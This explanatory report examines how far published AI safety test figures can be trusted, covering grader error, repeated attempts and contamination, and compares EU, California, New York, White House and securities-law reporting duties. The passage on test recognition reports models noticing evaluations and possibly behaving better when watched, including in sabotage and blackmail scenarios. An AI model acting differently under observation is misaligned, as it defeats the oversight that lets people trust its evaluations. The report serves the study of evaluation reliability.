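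The correction formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate wherever the developer applies it. The two middle rows of the table show a large violation of this assumption, since the same grader's false-alarm rate was almost four times as high when the agents had a memory. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.88 in the 400-request example, and the corrected rate becomes very unstable as J falls towards zero. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for the first model under test and 0.09 for the second. Correcting both models' results with one shared calibration can then favour the wrong model with high confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

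With only 12 flags, the developer could have someone read them. In a test of whether models would sabotage safety research, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed a subset of the transcripts that their grader had flagged and found that every one they reviewed was a false alarm (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Reading the flagged replies removes false alarms but doesn't find misses, so someone would also have to read a sample of the other 388 replies.

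### Repeated attempts

A user whose request fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.97ᵏ, which is about 26% for 10 attempts and 95% for 100. A developer could truthfully report either 3% or 95% for the same safeguard, so the figure means little without the number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing that number before the test.

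Independence is a strong assumption here. The 3% could also come from 12 requests that always work and 388 that never do. Making 100 attempts at each would then still give 3%. Real models presumably fall between these two cases, and the developer can only find out where by making the repeated attempts.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but its grader wrongly flags 2% of replies, independently each time. Over 100 attempts, the grader has an 87% chance of flagging at least one reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this inflates the apparent success of attack methods that rely on many tries, and recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

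### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A single run would show about 12 successes whether 12 requests always work or 400 requests each work 3% of the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this ambiguity in February 2026 in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The publication distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions the test could have included, of which the actual ones are a sample.

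If 12 of the 400 requests always work and the rest never do, every rerun gives exactly 3%. The benchmark rate then has no sampling error, but the generalized rate still has an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. If instead each request works 3% of the time, running all 400 ten times gives 4,000 independent results and reduces the standard error of both rates from 0.85 to 0.27 percentage points. An outsider who has the requests can re-measure the benchmark rate but can only estimate the generalized rate.

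Evaluators commonly average the scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get a standard error. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions, but too wide an interval for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the wider population.

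To get more out of the same data, AI 800-3 uses a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is well established in other fields. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, and the two determine the probability P of a correct answer:

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The abilities are fixed unknowns, and the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve of unknown width. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random quantities. A computer fits all of them at once to the full table of answers, then estimates an AI model's generalized accuracy by averaging P over the fitted curve of difficulties, which covers questions that nobody has written yet. For a test of harmful requests, "difficulty" would be how hard a request is to refuse.

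Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on 22 leading models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). Where the statistical model suited the data, it gave about the same generalized accuracy as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. It also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions proved to be. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the penguin questions produced more consistent results when the same question was repeated, but results varied more between questions. A safety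 team would want to know which of these patterns produced a failure rate, because a few requests that always get through need a different fix from a small risk on every request.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a fit can also fail unnoticed. In a first version of the simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a mixed model detected no clustering in data that the researchers had deliberately clustered. The three NIST benchmarks also measure knowledge and reasoning, where wrong answers are common. A safety test with 12 failures gives the method much less information.

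### Errors that no interval covers

Generalized accuracy covers only requests like those in the test, and real use may differ. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from scholars who evaluated 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, describes a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real use. The scholars call their own findings preliminary but consistent with those reports. The last four errors in the following table contribute to such gaps, and running a larger version of the same test does not reduce them.

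| Source of error | Does more data shrink it? |
|---|---|
| Chance in the choice of requests | Yes, with more requests |
| Requests that resemble each other | Yes, with more templates, but hardly with more variants |
| Grader mistakes | Only with more human-graded replies |
| Unstated number of attempts | No, the developer has to state it |
| Weak elicitation | No, it takes better prompts and tools, or more time |
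| A test of the wrong thing | No, it takes a different test |
| Contaminated test items | No, it takes items the model has never seen |
| Recognition of the test | No, it takes more realistic tests or evidence from real use |

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a biology task when given only a bare prompt may succeed with search tools, worked examples, several attempts or extra training. A low score from weak elicitation is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Repeating the test many times would narrow the confidence interval around that score, but the score would still be too low.

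Outside evaluators often have little time for this work. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release but got four. A voluntary industry standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, and we don't know what it would have found with 16 more days.

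Even small differences in prompting can change how models rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of an earlier project called HELM. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average was only 0.25 on four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match a label exactly, probably because HELM showed the models a few worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these correlations are very rough.

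That study was mainly about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Desai and colleagues found that this mostly held for tests of capabilities such as reasoning, but that tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between pairs of tests were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a refusal benchmark that makes its model look good and report the score accurately.

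BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct option is "not answerable". A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. The scoring method also affected how models ranked. Two benchmarks that both used an AI grader tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things.

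Safety tests may disagree because safety has many parts, and a model can be strong on some and weak on others, as Desai and colleagues point out. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the tests are bad. They also found tests that worked as intended. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of excessive refusal, as the designers of the excessive-refusal tests would expect. But if "refusal" covers several separate abilities, 3% on one refusal test is poor evidence about the others.

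Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. It makes the model look more able than it is on a capability test, and it can make the model look safer on a safety test, since a model trained on the 400 requests may have learned to refuse exactly those and little else. Ulurmak and Kurban list contamination among the main threats to benchmark results, but the error in a particular score is hard to measure without access to the training data. The usual remedy is to keep the items secret or write new ones. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). OpenAI took a smaller step in September, when it revised Astra's system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

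The last error occurs when models notice they are being tested and behave better because of it. In the AISI study, Souly and colleagues placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. But a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%.

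Such recognition could mean that the 3% understates the failure rate in cases where the model doesn't recognise the test. For a rough calculation, suppose that a model recognises the test in a share a of cases and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in the remaining cases is then 0.03/(1 − a), which is 4.7% if a is 36% and 30% if a is 90%. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives zero for any a below 100%, so it doesn't help interpret a clean result like AISI's.

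Nobody knows a, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied this in six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary chats. The probe scored above 0.7 in every model at the best point of measurement, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at most 6.1% of any model's outputs showed even a weak sign of suspicion, and the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like were mostly not the ones that drew such remarks. The probe may partly be detecting the differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary chats. Even so, counting remarks looks like a poor way to estimate a.

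More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and gave their simulation ordinary tasks. The best model correctly distinguished the results from records of real use only 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to the models, perhaps because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is itself suspicious.

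Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who work at the evaluator Apollo Research and at OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. In 2025, Anthropic chose not to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

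## What must developers report to regulators, and how accurate must it be?

Two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, currently require developers of the most advanced AI models to report on the models' dangers. A third, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six American companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, and securities law penalises companies that mislead their investors. None of these laws or commitments sets a margin of error for test scores. They mostly require developers to be truthful and careful, and let developers choose the tests and the precision.

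### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

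The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and later, but this doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

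The Act has little detail on how to test a model. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

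### What goes into an EU model report

A developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. In it, the developer must argue in detail that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The developer must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, even unfavorable ones, and explain how it ran and scored each test and what it did to bring out the model's full ability.

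Developers must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. These samples help officials understand a test, but they are far too few to check a rate. If a model answered 12 of 400 harmful requests, five random transcripts would have about a 14% chance of including any of the 12. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so developers need to keep the transcripts. The Code also requires them to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years.

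Developers must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version containing its justification for going ahead. The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds, and normally every six months for its most capable models. Developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

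### How accurate an EU evaluation must be

The Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A developer might demonstrate it with a large enough sample, repeated runs, measures of statistical significance or figures on how often human graders agreed. External validity means the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

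The Code doesn't define how large a sample must be to meet these standards, or how close two results must be to count as consistent. A developer that tested 400 requests and one that tested 4,000 could both argue that they had met the standard. The standards are still demanding, and external validity is particularly hard to show, so some critics argue that the law requires more than current tests can provide.

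The Code is more specific about elicitation. Evaluators must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers could to bring out a model's abilities, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but a developer that allowed only the four days SecureBio got for GPT-6 Astra would need to explain why.

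Estimates of risk can be much rougher than test results. A developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely, impact: high". But for the main risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, it must set measurable levels, defined in terms of the model's capabilities, at which it will act.

The Code requires developers to account for uncertainty with an "appropriate" safety margin, but doesn't specify its size. Suppose a developer has decided that a model scoring 0.80 on a virology test would need stronger safeguards, and its new model scores 0.78. Before concluding that the new model doesn't need them, the developer has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the test, safeguards that users may get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

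The Code comes closest to setting a numerical tolerance in a rule that exempts developers from some of the work, including outside evaluation, for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one. For a model to qualify, its scores on relevant benchmarks must be lower than or equal to the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the Code doesn't define "negligible".

Suppose the earlier model answered 240 of 400 questions correctly (60%) and the new one answered 248 (62%). If the two sets of results are independent, the 2-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. One reader could call the gap negligible because it isn't statistically significant. Another could object that the new model's true lead might be almost 9 points. The second reading seems closer to the Code's intent, because the Code also requires developers to leave a wide enough safety margin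 for measurement errors. On that reading, a small test makes the exemption harder to get.

### Outside evaluators in the EU

A developer that has signed the Code must also get qualified independent evaluators to test its model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody suitable, it must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Developers often pay for such tests, but the Code doesn't specify whether a fee counts as financial dependence.

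The Model Report includes any available reports by these evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. Including a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it. The AI Office may therefore receive two different figures for the same ability, and the Code has no procedure for deciding between them.

The Code's provision on assurance is separate from outside evaluators' testing of the model and concerns the company itself. A developer must assign someone to tell its board whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, with help from external auditors where appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities. An internal auditor could assess these processes well without recomputing any test scores.

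### What a false statement costs in the EU

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on grounds including infringing the Act and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. There is no separate exception for good faith, so a developer that honestly believed its number but never checked it could be liable, although one that took proper care and still got a number wrong should not be.

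The wording on misleading information appears next to the Commission's power to request documents, so it most clearly covers answers to such requests. A false figure in a Model Report that the developer sent unprompted would more likely count as a breach of the underlying duties. No court has yet decided this.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, so a developer in the EU has to consider that an official might rerun its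 tests.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

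When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely decides which results it has to disclose. If the framework doesn't include a test of repeated attempts, the law doesn't require the developer to run one or to disclose that it didn't.

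The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They fill a gap in the public reports, since a company might use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

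SB 53 sets no standard of accuracy for any of these documents. It doesn't require sample sizes, confidence intervals or a description of the grading. It encourages developers to follow industry best practices in their disclosures but states that they don't have to. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must then keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to keep the transcripts behind their figures.

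The law prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The prohibition isn't limited to official reports, so it could cover a launch post or an interview. It would cover a false figure for how often a model helps users build a nerve agent, but probably not one for how a model responds to suicidal users, because such harm rarely reaches 50 people in a single incident.

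The prohibition exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that 3% of attempts to get help with a chemical weapon succeed, and sincerely believes this, but nobody at the company has compared its AI grader's labels with a human's. The statement would be in good faith, but the developer might struggle to show that it was reasonable. If the staff also knew that most users succeeded after a hundred attempts, the developer's good faith would be in doubt too.

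Lawmakers weakened this part of the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers. Smaller developers are also prohibited from making false statements, but they don't face that fine.

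California's officials receive summaries rather than logs, so they would probably need help, perhaps from an employee, to discover a false figure. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of December 2026, the act is not yet in force. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. It sets the same thresholds for models and companies, requires the same transparency reports, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements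 with the same exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

New York's rules differ from California's in some ways. Large developers will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York text has no equivalent of California's protection for employees who report violations.

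The new office will be able to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. This power could eventually matter more than the penalties, because the office could use it to ask for sample sizes or margins of error without a new law. It hasn't had the chance to do so yet.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers. First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives the internal team's and external auditor's reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

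The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also leaves out most of what would make an audit informative to outsiders: qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence, testing methods and a duty to publish what they find.

The companies and the administration set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee is to meet to review its compliance. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they settle the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess.

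The external auditors will assess whether controls work rather than certify a score. For the developer that tested 400 requests, a control might be a rule that staff rerun the test after every change to the model, or that a person reads every reply the grader flags. An auditor could inspect a sample of changes and confirm that staff followed both rules. That would make the reported 3% more credible but would not show that it was right. If the grader consistently missed a certain type of harmful reply, staff could follow both rules and still publish the wrong rate.

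The accord suggests that its steps might later become law. Congress already has stronger proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major bills or drafts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

### What securities law adds

A developer that sells shares to the public also has a duty to be truthful to investors. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have had this duty for years. Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026, when it sold 980 million shares at $83 each in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

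Before such an offering, a company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defense.

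Damages under securities law can be far larger than penalties under the AI laws. Suppose a prospectus like Anthropic's contained a false safety figure, and the shares fell from $83 to $73 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $9.8 billion in total, less any part of the fall that the company could trace to other causes. California's maximum penalty for the same false statement would be $1 million.

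Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers false or misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares, including statements outside the prospectus. Courts have applied it to press releases and other public communications that investors would rely on, which could include a system card. The rule also covers private share sales, so unlisted developers are not exempt. But suing is harder than under section 11, because investors must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

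A statement can be true and still break these rules. For example, a developer that ran only 20 cases could truthfully report that "the model failed in 0% of cases", but leaving out the number of cases could make the statement misleading if investors would consider that number important. Because courts judge materiality from an investor's point of view in both kinds of lawsuit, a danger to the public that hardly affects the company's value may not count as material.

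Ratings such as "low risk" are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong isn't a false statement of fact. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, if the sentence also contained a false fact, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer would be in a similar position if it told investors it believed catastrophic risk was low when its own safety staff had warned that the tests couldn't support that conclusion.

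Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995 because companies were afraid to publish them. In private lawsuits, a listed company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as such and adds meaningful, specific warnings about what could make the results differ. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its filters had been off for months probably couldn't rely on a warning that they "may fail".

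This protection has large gaps for a company like Anthropic. It doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, although judges have developed a similar doctrine that can protect forecasts there if they carry adequate warnings. It also doesn't restrict lawsuits by the SEC. The statutory definition of a forward-looking statement centres on finances and on management's plans for its business and products, so a company's plan to strengthen its safeguards next year probably fits. A prediction of how often attackers will succeed next year fits less clearly. A measured rate for last month doesn't fit, even with cautionary language, because it describes the past.

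### How the regimes treat one wrong number

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What goes to whom | Standard for figures | False or misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Code is voluntary | All relevant results, with samples, to the AI Office | Scientific rigour and a safety margin | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if intentional or negligent |
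| California, SB 53 | In force | Summaries of results to the public; internal-use summaries to the state | None beyond truthfulness | Up to $1 million, unless in good faith and reasonable |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None beyond truthfulness, but the regulator can add rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, with the same exception |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors' reports to a board committee | None yet | No penalty |
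| US securities law | In force | Material information to investors | No material misstatement or misleading omission | Damages to investors; SEC action |

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 12 of 400 requests for help with chemical weapons, and an outsider later finds that the true count was 18 because the grader had missed six. The true rate was 4.5%, not the reported 3%. The corrected rate is within the original confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, but that doesn't excuse the grading error.

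In the EU, the outcome would depend on whether the developer had been negligent. If it had never tested its grader against human labels, it would also struggle to argue that the evaluation was internally valid. In California, the attorney general would have to show that the error was material, and the developer could reply that it had been honest and reasonable. Materiality would be much easier to show if the developer had promised to delay any model with a rate above 4%. If the 3% had appeared in a prospectus, honesty would not protect the company under section 11, but investors would have to show that the difference mattered to them. Under the accord, the auditor might tell the board committee that a control had failed, with no penalty to follow.

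None of these outcomes depends on whether 1.5 percentage points is too much in itself. However, a developer can bind itself to a numerical tolerance by including one in its published framework. California penalises large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks, and New York will do the same. If a developer promised in its framework that people would grade at least 200 replies per test, or that a rerun would match every published rate within one percentage point, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. Some voluntary reporting templates already call for such details.

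The same rule gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. If passed, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, could counter this by requiring the state's new AI office to adopt minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

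## How well do published figures hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders checking a company's safety figure usually have only what the company chose to publish about it, which is seldom enough to repeat the test. A few reviewers have also seen private records, mostly at Anthropic, and reported few wrong numbers there. More often, they reported conclusions that the numbers didn't fully support, or wording that obscured how close a number was to a limit.

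### Tracing a score back to its evidence

To trace a published failure rate of 3% back to its evidence, a reader needs details such as the number of requests, the model version and the grader's accuracy. Several groups of researchers have written templates for developers to report these details.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM*, a standard for the evaluation results in developers' model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. It requires developers to explain which threat a test relates to and what score would be worrying, give the number of questions and an example, and describe the grading. They must also state which version of the model they tested, how they tried to bring out its full ability, how uncertain the scores are, how well people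 do on the same questions, and how the results led to their conclusion about risk. OpenAI's "0% of cases" for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different kind of test, but it would not meet these requirements because it was published without the number of cases.

*Audit Cards* focuses more on the evaluator. An audit card records who the auditors are, what they set out to examine, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. *Audit Cards* compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or access to the model. An audit card would record, for example, that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra.

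Dhar and colleagues (2025) proposed *EvalCards*, or Evaluation Disclosure Cards, after surveying how researchers report evaluations. They found three persistent weaknesses: results are hard to reproduce, they are hard to find and follow, and the reports don't give regulators what they need. An EvalCard is meant to summarize the essentials in one standard format for both researchers and people deciding whether to use a model.

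Only about 3% of the scores collected for an evaluation-record framework published in June 2026 had complete documentation of their set-up. A score counts as incomplete whether it lacks one detail or all of them, so the other 97% aren't necessarily untraceable. Still, a reader who picks a published score at random should expect to have to guess at some detail of its set-up.

A template can only show whether the information is there. A developer could fill in every field truthfully and still have tested the wrong thing. False entries look the same as true ones, so finding them requires comparing the published document with the records behind it. METR has done this for parts of several Anthropic reports, and its reviews are the most detailed public examples.

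### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. A model that could do research by itself might, for example, speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields.

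Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests for this ability that the scores no longer ruled much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

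METR reviewed the argument and found that this sentence left out a good deal. Five of the 16 participants had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, and explained that after follow-up messages the five either turned out to have had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model. But Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended and, in Anthropic's view, "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate sentence, which stated that one participant didn't directly answer and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

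METR said Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey response as a negative one. This error can be checked using only the survey form and the messages, without any judgement about AI, and Anthropic could fix it by changing one sentence. METR expected Anthropic to do so and removed the complaint from an updated version of its review.

Correcting the count barely strengthens the argument, though, because the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or at 45%. The fifteen people who ticked it could therefore have thought that the model would probably fall short, but not have been surprised if it didn't. That makes their answers a poor basis for calling the risk very low. A survey of 1,600 people with the same options would have had the same problem.

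METR rated each problem by how much it weakened the argument. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and a "significant" one added meaningful uncertainty without overturning it. No problem received the third grade, "critical", which METR reserved for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. The remedies in the table come partly from METR's recommendations.

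| Problem | METR's rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Correct the sentence |
| Lowest option covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Add an option such as "under 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Add other evidence, such as trends in the efficiency of training methods |
| Argument considers only full automation | Significant | Consider partial automation too |
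| No argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields | Significant | Compare AI's progress in the different fields |
| Only 16 answers | Minor | Ask more people |
| Follow-up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Follow up with everyone |
| Title and labels that hint at the expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |

Only the first row concerns an incorrect record. METR's doubts about the staff's judgement come partly from its own experiments. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The fourth row concerns a gap in the reasoning that no survey could fill. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously even though nobody had been fully replaced.

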